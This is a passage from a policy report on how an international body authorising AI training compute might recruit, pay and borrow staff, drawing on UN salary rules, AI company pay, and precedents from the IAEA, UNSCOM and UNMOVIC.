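A membership rule would shut out most of the people who do the work the custodian has to judge. It also could not give each of 193 states a post, because there are only 60. A body this small would need regional groups like the IAEA's, with states in each region taking turns.

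A contribution rule fits the supply of experts much better, but it still gives the United States 13 posts, when its share of researchers by place of work would give it 25. By the UN's own figures, the states underrepresented among its staff in 2024 included the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Germany, several of which are central to AI or the chip industry, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are investing heavily in data centres. UN recruiters who want geographic balance already have reason to look for candidates in those places. France and Canada, which also have strong AI research, were above their ranges.

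These states are under-represented partly because qualified people there have better offers, so entitling them to more posts wouldn't guarantee applicants. Pay is likely to decide whether people apply. A contribution rule would also give the most posts to nationals of the countries whose companies had the most to gain from the custodian's decisions. That is more acceptable for engineers and evaluators, whose work colleagues can check, than for key-holders. A custodian could set separate nationality limits for key-holders.

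Geographic quotas count staff by nationality, so it matters that researchers often work in a different country from the one where they studied. A Chinese citizen who joined from a laboratory in California would normally count towards China's share, and an Indian or Iranian citizen from the same laboratory towards India's or Iran's. A custodian could therefore recruit experts from countries with few AI companies of their own, and it would find more suitable candidates from under-represented states than the locations of AI companies suggest. But recruiters who looked only at nationality could meet every geographic target while hiring most of their specialists from the same few companies. Those companies would then have far more sympathetic staff inside the custodian than any government had.

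## Can UN salaries attract leading machine-learning experts?

The United Nations pays its professionals well for a public employer. A new recruit at P-5, the highest grade below director, takes home about $181,000 a year in New York. Someone in an ordinary taxed job there would need a salary of about $295,000 to match that. AI companies pay many of their engineers far more. But the UK has staffed an institute that tests AI models, even though its employees take home less than the UN would pay them, so the pay gap alone doesn't show that the UN can't recruit leading experts.

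### How the UN sets professional pay

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, decided in 1921 that its salaries should compare favourably with those of the highest-paid national civil service, according to ICSC's *The International Civil Service Commission* (2023). UNDP's *Salary Surveys* explains that this rule, known as the Noblemaire principle, is meant to let an international organisation recruit from all its member states, including those that pay best.

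The US federal civil service has so far always been the highest-paid service. The ICSC checked again in 2025 and kept it as the comparator. Some members thought the Austrian and French services worth a closer look, but US cash pay was 25.4 per cent higher than Austria's and 28.0 per cent higher than France's. UN organisations regretted that the study had not matched UN grades with those of the Swiss civil service, since more of their professionals work in Switzerland than in any other country.

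UN pay is deliberately higher than US federal pay. ICSC (2026) compares the take-home pay of UN staff in New York with that of US federal officials in Washington, after adjusting for the difference in living costs. The UN must stay between 10 and 20 per cent ahead, ideally at 15 per cent, and ICSC steps in if the lead falls to 13 per cent or reaches 17 per cent, its current level.

This calculation does not include what private companies pay machine-learning engineers. The US government itself struggles to compete for them, because the general federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 before tax. The UN sets its salaries by adding 17 per cent to federal pay, so it has most of the same difficulty.

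### From base salary to take-home pay

ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a gross and a net salary for each grade. The difference is the staff assessment, an internal tax of 17 per cent on the first $50,000, 24 per cent on the next $50,000, 30 per cent on the next $50,000 and 34 per cent on the rest. A new P-5 has a gross salary of $133,807 and pays $30,642 in staff assessment ($8,500 + $12,000 + $10,142), which leaves a net base salary of $103,165. Most governments do not tax that salary. The United States taxes its citizens who work for the UN, but the UN refunds the tax so that they are no worse off than their colleagues.

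ICSC then adds the post adjustment, so that pay buys roughly the same wherever staff work. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) gives the New York rate as 75.6 per cent from 1 February 2026. A new P-5 there takes home $103,165 × 1.756 = $181,158. The Vienna rate that month was 56.3 per cent, though rates outside the United States also move with the exchange rate.

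| Grade, lowest step | Net base salary | Take-home pay, New York | Take-home pay, Vienna | Taxed salary in New York City that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-3 | $71,335 | $125,000 | $111,000 | about $195,000 |
| P-4 | $86,027 | $151,000 | $134,000 | about $235,000 |
| P-5 | $103,165 | $181,000 | $161,000 | about $295,000 |
| D-1 (director) | $117,953 | $207,000 | $184,000 | about $345,000 |
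| Under-Secretary-General | $173,372 | $304,000 | $271,000 | about $530,000 |

The last column is an estimate for a single person who pays federal, state and city income tax and payroll taxes in 2026 and claims only the standard deductions. A married sole earner would need less, and so would someone in a state without income tax, where about $245,000 would match the P-5 salary. UN staff pay pension contributions and health insurance out of their take-home pay.

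Staff move up one step a year until step VII and one every two years after that. A P-5 who serves the seven years that the IAEA normally allows would therefore end on about $202,000 in New York at current rates, 11 per cent more than at the start.

Benefits add to this. A P-5 in New York with a dependent spouse receives a further 6 per cent, or about $10,900. The UN helps staff who work outside their home country with school fees, and it pays for removals, which cost an average of $19,138 between 2021 and 2023 when the organisation arranged them. Staff also receive a pension after a minimum period of service. These benefits are worth much less to a single researcher of 28 than to a 45-year-old with two children at school abroad.

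### Why UN pay is unlikely to rise soon

Living costs in New York would have justified a post adjustment of 79.3 per cent in February 2026. That would have raised UN pay to more than 17 per cent above US federal pay, so ICSC allowed only 75.6 per cent. The difference costs a new P-5 about $3,800 a year. Because New York is the base of the system, ICSC also scaled down the cost-of-living index of every other place by about 2 per cent. Staff in only 12 of the 54 places it reviewed that month received a real increase.

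In July 2026 ICSC proposed to the General Assembly that take-home pay in New York be frozen until the end of 2028. If prices there rose by 3 per cent a year, pay would lose about 8 per cent of its value between February 2026 and the end of the freeze, and other duty stations would eventually be affected. The Assembly makes the final decision, although FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) describes the freeze as already decided.

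Member states may want to reduce the UN's pay lead further. FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* records that the Assembly kept the current range for the lead but asked ICSC to explore a lower midpoint. If the lead fell from 17 per cent to 10, a new P-5 in New York would take home about $170,000. ICSC plans to report on a lower midpoint in 2028.

The staff federation, FICSA, opposes any reduction. Its *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026) cites an ICSC comparison of salaries and benefits in 25 places, in which the US federal package was more generous than the UN's in 21. The US package can be more generous even though UN salaries are 17 per cent higher, presumably because American officials posted abroad receive allowances that the comparison between New York and Washington leaves out. FICSA represents the people whose pay is at stake, but it is right that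 comparing salaries alone can mislead.

Some other international organisations pay more than the UN. In 2025 ICSC found that cash pay was 26.0 per cent higher at the OECD and 30.2 per cent higher at the World Bank, down from 28.2 and 36.6 per cent in 2020. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are legally UN agencies, but ICSC does not set their pay. Some ICSC members thought the comparison unfair because the World Bank earns its own income, while most UN bodies depend on what governments agree to pay. That explains why the World Bank can afford higher salaries, but a candidate with offers from both will still compare the pay.

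### What AI companies pay

California and New York require employers to state pay ranges in job advertisements, so ordinary offers are fairly easy to find. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs in the United States with a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares. The P-5 salary in New York, worth about $295,000 before tax, is just below that range. An Under-Secretary-General, the rank below Deputy Secretary-General, earns about as much as a research engineer near the top of the range.

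Company shares widen the pay gap. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large awards raise that average, and staff can sell shares in a private company only when it allows them to. Even so, an engineer with a $400,000 salary and $300,000 a year in shares would give up about $2.8 million before tax by spending seven years as a P-5 in New York, assuming neither package grew.

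The offers that make the news go to a much smaller group. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that such offers went only to a small number of senior people. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. One year of that package would pay sixty P-5s in New York for almost six years.

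No public employer can compete for the few leading machine-learning experts, and a compute custodian probably does not need them. It needs capable engineers, evaluators and inspectors, whose market pay is reflected in job advertisements.

The post adjustment would not help a custodian compete on pay, even if the custodian opened an office near the companies. San Francisco's rate was 79.7 per cent in February 2026, which would give a new P-5 about $185,000, only $4,000 more than in New York. The adjustment compensates staff for high rents and does not reflect what local employers pay.

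A specialist's grade can matter more than the salary scale itself. UNFPA's usual thresholds would put someone three years out of a doctorate at P-2. In New York, that grade's take-home pay is about $98,000, equivalent to about $147,000 before tax, which is less than half the minimum of Anthropic's pay range. Appointing the same person at P-5 would raise their pay by 84 per cent without any change to the scale. But ICSC heard in 2025 that organisations were saving money by creating more junior and mid-level posts.

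### How public AI bodies have recruited

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one of the best recruitment records of any public employer in the field. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. This pay combined an ordinary civil service salary with an allowance for technical talent, which was larger than the salary at the top of the range. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including people from the leading AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

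Someone earning £145,000 takes home about £88,600 after income tax and national insurance, or roughly $120,000 at $1.35 to the pound. The post adjustment for London was 81.4 per cent in February 2026, so a P-3 there would take home about $129,000 and a P-5 about $187,000. The institute's best-paid specialists would therefore have taken home more in a mid-level UN job in London.

This is the strongest evidence that a custodian could hire capable people on something like the UN scale. However, the UK civil service also offers a generous pension, and people who already lived in London didn't have to move abroad, find their partner a new job or leave after seven years. The institute gave them access to unreleased models and a large budget to test those models, which few employers outside the AI companies could offer. The number of people it hired also doesn't show how many turned it down, or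 how long those who accepted will stay.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. The Commission said in 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, and in 2025 it reported that the office had more than 125. This total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it is a poor measure of how many staff could evaluate a frontier model. The Commission hired many of the specialists as contract agents, who are temporary and paid less than permanent officials.

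The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of government, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the body and gave it a new mission. Federal pay rules limit what it can offer, but a specialist might have been more worried about whether the job would survive the next election in its original form. An international organisation is less exposed to any one country's elections, which could help it recruit.

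The UN has little experience of hiring for this kind of work. The 40 experts on its scientific panel on AI are not staff, and most of its other work on AI concerns policy. The nearest evidence comes from information technology. In 2022 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, told ICSC that more candidates were declining its offers, more staff were leaving, and specialists in IT and other digital fields were increasingly hard to attract and keep. ICSC's 2025 report again noted that organisations had difficulty recruiting technical staff.

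### What else keeps specialists away

The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) covers 28 organisations. It describes a recruitment process that is slow, has recurring bureaucratic bottlenecks and too little transparency, and is widely regarded as cumbersome. Organisations' computer systems often cannot exchange data, and personnel departments are short of staff. The inspector, Toshiya Hoshino, made seven recommendations, and the measures in his report include monitoring recruitment times more closely and having organisations accept one another's recent background checks.

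Slow hiring probably does more harm with scarce specialists than with other applicants. In 2011 the IAEA took 23 weeks to get from an advertisement to an appointment, and a machine-learning engineer with several offers would have accepted one long before then. The people still available after five months are disproportionately those whom nobody else wanted to hire, so a slow process lowers the quality of the shortlist even if the number of applications stays high. The IAEA's average of 142 applications per professional vacancy is therefore only weak evidence that it can attract the best candidates.

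A faster hiring process would also cost much less than higher salaries. The UK institute is backed by one government, whereas a custodian would have to satisfy governments that it had considered candidates from many countries. But the custodian could advertise for a type of specialist before any post was vacant, test applicants once and keep a list of those who passed. Security vetting would still take time, particularly for key-holders and staff with access to the keys.

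The lack of job security has become another obstacle. Participants in ICSC's 2025 discussions said that, unlike a typical national civil service, UN organisations offered neither job security nor career progression. The staff cuts of 2025 alone saved more than $1 billion across the UN system, according to FICSA, which attributes the estimate to the organisations' personnel managers. Budget cuts hamper recruitment because they leave fewer posts to fill and make outsiders aware that a new job may not last. A limit on length of service adds to the uncertainty, although candidates know about it in advance.

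If a custodian for AI compute relied on annual contributions, any large contributor might be tempted to pay late when a decision displeased it. Staff would then have to wonder whether refusing a company's application might lead to some of them losing their jobs. A custodian with its own secure source of income could avoid some of this risk.

#### Do people join for the mission?

In 2022, the staff federation CCISUA told ICSC that people often joined the UN for its values rather than its pay. It doubted that a job advertised worldwide could have no candidate willing to accept an offer in Geneva. ICAO replied, in effect, that the question was whether the people who wanted the job were good enough, not whether it could find any.

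A recent global survey of UN staff also found that benefits other than money had helped to attract them. But the survey covered only people who had accepted a UN job. It left out engineers who were deterred by the salary, whose motives a custodian would need to understand. The UK institute's record is better evidence, because its staff include people who gave up well-paid alternatives.

Even when mission matters a great deal, higher pay can improve recruitment. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) tested whether higher pay attracts people who care only about money, using a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico that announced different salaries at randomly chosen sites. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were no less inclined towards public service, and it made candidates more likely to accept the job. Candidates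 were less willing to accept jobs that were far away or in less attractive towns, though higher pay partly made up for this.

The experiment recruited for community development jobs in rural Mexico, which are very different from testing AI models in Vienna, and the gap between its two advertised salaries, 1,250 pesos a month, was tiny compared with a share package. It still weakens the argument that low pay is a useful filter for commitment. Its finding about distance also fits the difference between a London institute that mostly hired people who could live in London and an international secretariat that would ask most of its staff to emigrate.

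### Should a custodian pay its specialists more?

The UN already has a way to pay scarce specialists more, but organisations rarely use it. In 2015 the General Assembly approved a recruitment incentive for experts in highly specialised fields whom an organisation could not otherwise attract. It is worth up to 25 per cent of net base salary for each year of the contract, or about $26,000 a year for a new P-5. By 2022 only three organisations had paid it. The World Intellectual Property Organization gave a software developer in Geneva $17,500 in three instalments, UNICEF gave a partnerships specialist in Washington $15,000, and the UNDP had made one earlier payment.

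The organisations' personnel managers argued that low use was to be expected, because the incentive was for rare cases and many organisations had to change their own rules before they could pay it. Some ICSC members thought the phrase "highly specialized fields" was too vague. ICAO suggested that organisations should get the qualifying skills approved before making offers. All of these issues may have contributed to the low use. But $26,000 would do little to close a gap of several hundred thousand dollars, so a manager might reasonably decide that the incentive was not worth the paperwork.

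Staff representatives and ICSC members raised objections to the incentive, and these objections would apply more strongly to a separate pay scale. FICSA warned that candidates might use the incentive as a bargaining chip, which would favour men, who tend to do better in such negotiations. CCISUA worried about favouritism. UNISERV, another staff federation, feared that richer organisations would use extra payments to take specialists from poorer ones. One ICSC member recalled an organisation that once paid a generous "incentive bonus" to its entire staff.

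The same member pointed out that the only two recipients listed were British and American. This would be a serious problem for a custodian. Higher pay for AI specialists would go mostly to people who came from the few countries with large AI industries or had worked there. Governments that already suspected the custodian of serving those countries would see their own nationals in lower-paid jobs at the custodian.

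Unequal pay can also cause resentment among staff who depend on each other. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a model would need inspectors to check where the model was trained and lawyers to defend the refusal. If the evaluator earned three times as much as either, the inspectors and lawyers might well ask why their own skills were valued so much less. Nuclear inspectors could ask the same, since they also have rare knowledge and lives depend on their work. The UN has set pay by the level of a job, not the market for a skill, and a single exception would lead to requests for others.

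The UK's approach answers some of these objections. The allowance is separate from the civil service grade, and the government can set it by published criteria instead of private negotiation and reduce it for new recruits if market salaries fall. A custodian could do the same without changing its ordinary salary scale. Its allowance would need to be much larger than the UN's 25 per cent and come with a clear list of the jobs that qualified. Evaluators and hardware security engineers have obvious alternatives in industry. Key-holders are a harder case, because a large allowance might attract better candidates but also give them more to lose by offending whoever decided on their reappointment.

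Another approach is to appoint specialists at higher grades. UNISERV recommended that organisations update their job descriptions and levels, and said that outdated job titles made some attractive posts look less important than they were. Appointing at a higher grade needs no new pay scale, but moving a P-5 specialist up two grades to D-2 raises take-home pay in New York by only 26 per cent, from $181,000 to $229,000, which is about the lead in pay that the OECD already has. It also gives the title and rank of a senior director to someone who may manage no staff.

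The third option is to stay outside the UN's pay system, as the World Bank and the OECD do. In 2025 the ICSC counted 17 organisations, besides the UN itself, that had formally accepted its authority. The OPCW was not on the list, although it uses the UN's professional grades, so a technical treaty body can use the grades without joining the system. A new organisation could stay out from the start much more easily than the IAEA could leave now. It would lose the common rules, which stop organisations from competing for each other's staff and make it easier for people to move between them. That loss would matter little for machine-learning specialists, since few other UN bodies employ them, but more for lawyers and administrators.

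Cost alone would not rule out any of these options. A custodian with sixty specialists, all at P-5 in New York, would spend about $10.9 million a year on their take-home pay. Doubling that pay would add the same amount again, a small sum for governments that want to control training runs worth billions. Getting governments to agree would be harder. The General Assembly left the allowance for staff members' children unchanged for twelve years, despite ICSC's recommendations, and it has told ICSC to keep overall costs down in its current review. ICSC's summary of the package it finished in July 2026 covers family support, mobility, rent and remote work, but mentions no extra pay for scarce skills. Governments that are cutting thousands of other posts would find it awkward to vote for much higher salaries for new posts, particularly if most of the money went to nationals of the richest members.

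## Can an organisation borrow the experts it cannot hire?

An organisation that can't afford an expert may still be able to borrow one, because the lender often keeps paying their salary. Suppose an AI company lent a compute custodian an engineer whose salary and shares came to $700,000 a year. The custodian would get someone it could not hire on a P-5 salary. Ten such engineers would cost the company $7 million a year, a small sum for a business that spends billions on training runs. A government could lend staff from a national laboratory in the same way. Either lender would probably want something in return, even if only a better understanding of how the custodian works.

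### Who pays and who gives the orders

International organisations borrow expertise in six main ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gives the orders | What the lender or expert gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The organisation or the lender, depending on the agreement | The organisation, though the lender controls the job the person returns to | Staff with international experience |
| Cost-free expert | A government | The organisation | Progress on work that the government cares about |
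| Junior professional officer | A government | The organisation | A way into the secretariat for its young graduates |
| Consultant | The organisation | The organisation, within a contract for a defined task | A fee and useful contacts |
| Roster of trained inspectors | The organisation during a mission, the usual employer the rest of the time | The organisation during a mission | Employees with extra training |
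| Support programme | A government | The government's own laboratories, on tasks agreed with the organisation | Work for its laboratories and a say in methods |

In the first three arrangements, the person works inside the secretariat and owes it the same loyalty as other staff. But the lender can end the arrangement or refuse to extend it, as the Soviet government did with Vladimir Yakimetz.

### What the IAEA borrows

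Sixteen member states have agreements to provide the IAEA with junior professional officers. They paid for 57 between June 2023 and June 2025, according to the IAEA's staffing report. Most of the sixteen are rich, but China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also take part. Sponsors usually pay for their own nationals, who gain experience that helps them compete for permanent posts. The United Nations has begun to track how many of its own junior officers, called associate experts, move into staff jobs.

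These officers do little for an organisation that needs senior specialists now, but they may ease a shortage in five or ten years. The IAEA's safeguards department is looking for donors to fund up to 20 more posts at P-1 and P-2 in a programme to develop technical staff.

In June 2025, 122 of the IAEA's 280 consultants (44 per cent) came from developing countries, compared with 35 per cent of its regular professional staff. India supplied 23. Consultants make the agency's workforce more diverse, but they have no staff contract and their work has a fixed end date. They also need other clients, who may include companies with an interest in the agency's advice. The agency has tightened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts and tells managers to look for such conflicts when choosing consultants.

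The ratio of one consultant to every four regular professionals overstates reliance on consultants, because many of them work only part of the year. The UN Secretariat's staffing report for 2022–2023 therefore converted consultants' work into full-time equivalents for the first time. Spending is another measure of reliance. The IAEA spent €18.7 million on consultants, experts and translators in 2024, less than 5 per cent of what it spent on staff, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025).

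The number of cost-free experts at the agency is harder to determine. Its staffing report doesn't count them, and refers to a portal where member states can find general information. The accounts value all contributions in kind at €10.2 million, mostly for the use of buildings, so that figure can include very little of the work that governments' experts do for free. These documents list the nationality of every consultant, but not of the experts whom governments pay.

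#### Support programmes

The safeguards department also gets help from specialists who never join the secretariat. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission worked on 281 tasks for it in 28 technical areas, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Twenty states were contributing in June 2013, and their contributions in cash and in kind had exceeded €20 million in 2012 (IAEA, *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of the safeguards system*, 2013). US national laboratories provide much of the American help, and an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory coordinates it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

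The agency couldn't easily buy some of this help, because its inspectors have to practise in real nuclear plants and it doesn't own any. It held 34 of its 78 staff courses in 2024–25 outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities, and these courses relied heavily on member states for the sites and the people.

Lenders also help to design the agency's methods. The agency decides how closely to watch a state by estimating how long that state would need to make enough material for a bomb by each possible route, and it inspects shorter routes more often. These estimates depend partly on a model secret plant with standard processing times, which experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped to define. The 13 included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons and know the subject well. A state outside this group might still ask why its inspections depend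 on other governments' engineers. Nothing suggests that those engineers skewed the result, and it would have been hard for Americans and Russians to skew it together. The question would be much harder to answer if a single state had lent all the experts.

The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements to its methods and equipment are "evermore dependent on extrabudgetary contributions and in-kind support", according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The document's 17 top priorities for outside help include AI tools for analysts and better knowledge of AI among staff. The safeguards department also wants to explore a fund that could accept contributions from private companies.

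Voluntary funding can fall quickly. It made up 36 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2024, after falling by almost 12 per cent in a year, partly because donors gave less for work in Ukraine.

### The UN's free military officers

In the early 1990s, UN peacekeeping grew much faster than the headquarters that ran it. By 1993 the UN had more than 70,000 troops and police in the field, but member states had not paid for enough staff in New York to plan and supply the missions. Governments lent military officers instead and kept paying their salaries. The UN called them gratis personnel, and by the middle of the decade its peacekeeping department had more than a hundred. The practice spread beyond peacekeeping. The United States, for instance, lent around twenty investigators and lawyers to the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

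Most of the officers came from rich countries, since few poor ones could afford to pay an officer to work in New York for someone else. Developing states objected that this gave rich countries extra influence over missions mostly in poor ones, and bypassed the duty to recruit widely. Free staff also made it easier for the largest contributors to refuse money for regular posts open to candidates from any country.

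In September 1997 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to phase the officers out. Its resolution 51/243 allowed the UN to accept free personnel only for very specialised work that its own staff could not do, or for temporary and urgent help with new or larger mandates. The UN could not use them in place of staff it should have recruited. The restrictions did not cover junior professional officers.

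The lent officers had left by early 1999, just before the Security Council created large missions in Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone. The following year a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, examined the department. The *Report of the Panel on United Nations Peace Operations* (2000) found 32 officers planning and guiding military operations for 27,000 troops, and nine police staff responsible for up to 8,600 police. The Assembly then began to approve many new posts.

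The new missions would have strained the department in any case, so the phase-out explains only part of the shortage. The officers lent for free had hidden how few staff the member states were paying for, and the Assembly removed them without fully replacing them. If it had approved the new posts before the officers left, it could have met the developing states' objections without losing capacity.

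### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had a small permanent staff and formed most of its inspection teams from experts whom governments lent and usually went on paying. Some of them had worked on such weapons, experience that no secretariat could have recruited quickly. Inspectors used it to establish that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

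The governments that lent the experts also had intelligence services. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. American officials said their intelligence support was meant to help the inspectors. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the reports made that charge much more credible. UNSCOM had withdrawn in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and it never returned.

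Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had different staffing rules. Security Council resolution 1284 of December 1999 required its staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the Charter, drawn from "the broadest possible geographical base". They worked on UN contracts, and the commission didn't depend on donors because a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for it. Its head, Hans Blix, who had previously led the IAEA, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

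UNMOVIC couldn't keep hundreds of inspectors on the payroll while Iraq refused to admit them, so it ran training courses of several weeks, after which most trainees returned to their ordinary jobs and joined a roster. By late 2002 the roster held several hundred people from dozens of countries. Inspections began on 27 November, 19 days after the Security Council demanded them in resolution 1441, whereas ordinary recruitment would have taken months.

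UNSCOM veterans complained that its successor, UNMOVIC, had given up too much experience. But UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months and reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, while the US and British governments were insisting that it had. The search after the invasion found no stockpiles either. This is a good sign that UNMOVIC was independent of those two governments, which had supplied much of UNSCOM's expertise, although we can't tell from one case how much was due to the staffing rules and how much to its leadership.

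A UN contract changes who pays an inspector during a mission, but an inspector on a roster still has an employer at home, who must agree to release them, perhaps at short notice. On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty would nevertheless rely on a list of inspectors, since a permanent inspectorate would have very little to do. The OPCW employs its own inspectors, who work all year, and rehires some former ones.

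### Does borrowing solve the shortage?

Borrowing experts avoids the UN salary scale and slow recruitment, but it doesn't create any new ones. If a national laboratory has three people who can tell whether someone has tampered with a chip, it will be reluctant to lend even one. The lender also chooses whom to offer, and may keep its best people.

Short loans make poor use of people who have a lot to learn. If a newcomer needs 18 months to become fully competent, as assumed earlier, someone on a two-year loan works at full competence for only 25 per cent of it, compared with 79 per cent of a seven-year stay. The two-year figure rises to 75 per cent if the expert already knows the technology and needs only six months to learn the organisation's procedures. Loans therefore suit narrow technical tasks much better than leading an inspection or judging an application.

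Loans also change the form that capture can take. A company that bribes an official commits a crime that other staff may notice, but a government that lends eight of an organisation's twelve model evaluators can halt testing by calling them home, without giving a reason. Even if the evaluators are honest, their manager will know what the organisation would lose by offending their government. The risk therefore moves from the official to the lender, and it reaches staff who are not on loan.

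An organisation can reduce the risk by giving the same task to several lenders. The IAEA does this with environmental samples, the traces of material that inspectors collect at nuclear sites. In 2012 the agency took 504 samples and sent 949 sub-samples to outside laboratories, nearly two for each sample, though some went for different kinds of test. Its network then included 20 laboratories in nine member states and the European Commission. The agency also codes the samples, so a laboratory doesn't know where they came from.

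A custodian could ask AI institutes in two or three countries to test the same model independently, and then compare their results. It couldn't easily hide whose model it was, because a specialist would probably recognise a leading model from its answers. The comparison would be the main safeguard, and it would work only if the institutes belonged to governments unlikely to share a bias.

### Borrowing from AI companies

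Companies employ many of the people a custodian would most like to borrow. An engineer on loan from an applicant has a reason to be lenient, while one from a rival has a reason to be strict and might also learn the applicant's technical secrets. If the custodian kept lent staff away from applications by their employer and its rivals, they would have almost nothing to assess, because so few companies train the largest models. They could safely do other work, such as building test software that the custodian's own staff then checked, or teaching new inspectors how a training run works.

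In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his own company to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This is closer to the reverse of borrowing an expert, since the company provides access and someone else supplies the expert. Such access could help a custodian recruit, because access to unreleased models is part of what drew specialists to the UK's institute.

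Embedded evaluators also depend on their host for access, because the companies' commitments are voluntary. A company could limit what its evaluators see or end the arrangement after a report it disliked. IAEA inspectors are in a stronger position because their right to enter a plant comes from an agreement with the state. A custodian could make access a condition of approving a training run, so a company that shut evaluators out would lose its permission.

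Legal access would not stop evaluators from growing close to the people they work beside every day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns teams of supervisors to individual large banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. He found staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up, and identified regulatory capture as part of the problem.

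Embedding six evaluators at each of five companies would also take up thirty of a custodian's sixty specialists. Moving the evaluators between companies every year or two would limit their friendships with company staff, but they would arrive at each new company knowing its competitors' secrets. The companies might well resist rotation for that reason, although it is the measure most likely to keep the evaluators independent.

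## Which staffing rules would suit a body that authorises AI compute?

Before a compute custodian hired anyone, its founders would have to decide who may serve, for how long, and who chooses them. They would find little to copy, because researchers have worked out the powers of international AI bodies in far more detail than their terms of employment.

### Staff in the existing proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI development, four of which would require an authority to approve training runs in advance. One of the most detailed designs of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025),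 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval for those above 10²².

Under this draft, a technical body with seven divisions would track chips, check how their owners use them and review training runs. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would appoint the Director-General and could recall them. The council would act only by consensus, so neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term.

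The articles that set up the body and its approvals don't limit how long other staff may serve, and they contain no rules on nationality, pay or vetting. Training runs would need written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector, neither of them an international civil servant, and either could refuse or demand changes. The draft therefore relies on two rivals watching each other, whereas a custodian would rely on independent staff. The draft's approach avoids the search for neutral experts, but it offers no protection against a dangerous run that both governments want, because no other country could block it.

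The draft also gives countries 120 days to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can reach. In 2011 the IAEA took an average of 38 weeks (266 days) to fill a post, so the first inspectors would almost certainly be on loan.

A similar draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, would create a council of 15 governments. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and countries would elect the other ten for two-year terms, with the seats spread across regions. This regional rule covers governments, not staff.

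Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building an agency in five stages from the national institutes that test AI models. He points to an agreement between the British and American institutes to explore staff exchanges. He also suggests a permanent secretariat to provide continuity between the AI summits, because each host government currently provides its own. His five stages cover the agency's tasks but not its terms of employment.

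#### Joint research centres

Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, go further on staffing because they have to attract researchers. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Building CERN for AI* that programme directors lead projects lasting five to seven years. A board that checks whether the centre keeps to its mission would replace its members in stages. Departing members would propose their successors, subject to approval by the member states, so that knowledge passes from one to the next. This rule could also preserve an insider group, as personal ties between successive auditors may do in China.

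The Centre for Future Generations' earlier *CERN for AI* gives a rare figure for pay, budgeting an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. This is the total cost of employing someone, not a salary, but it is a much more realistic basis for hiring AI specialists than the UN scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical jobs, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical jobs at the EU's AI Office.

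The two CERN reports also cover vetting. The Centre for Future Generations recommends occasional integrity tests of employees and a programme to detect insider threats in the most sensitive part of the centre. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the centre agree in advance which AI capabilities would trigger wider security clearances, because it might otherwise have to improvise them in a crisis.

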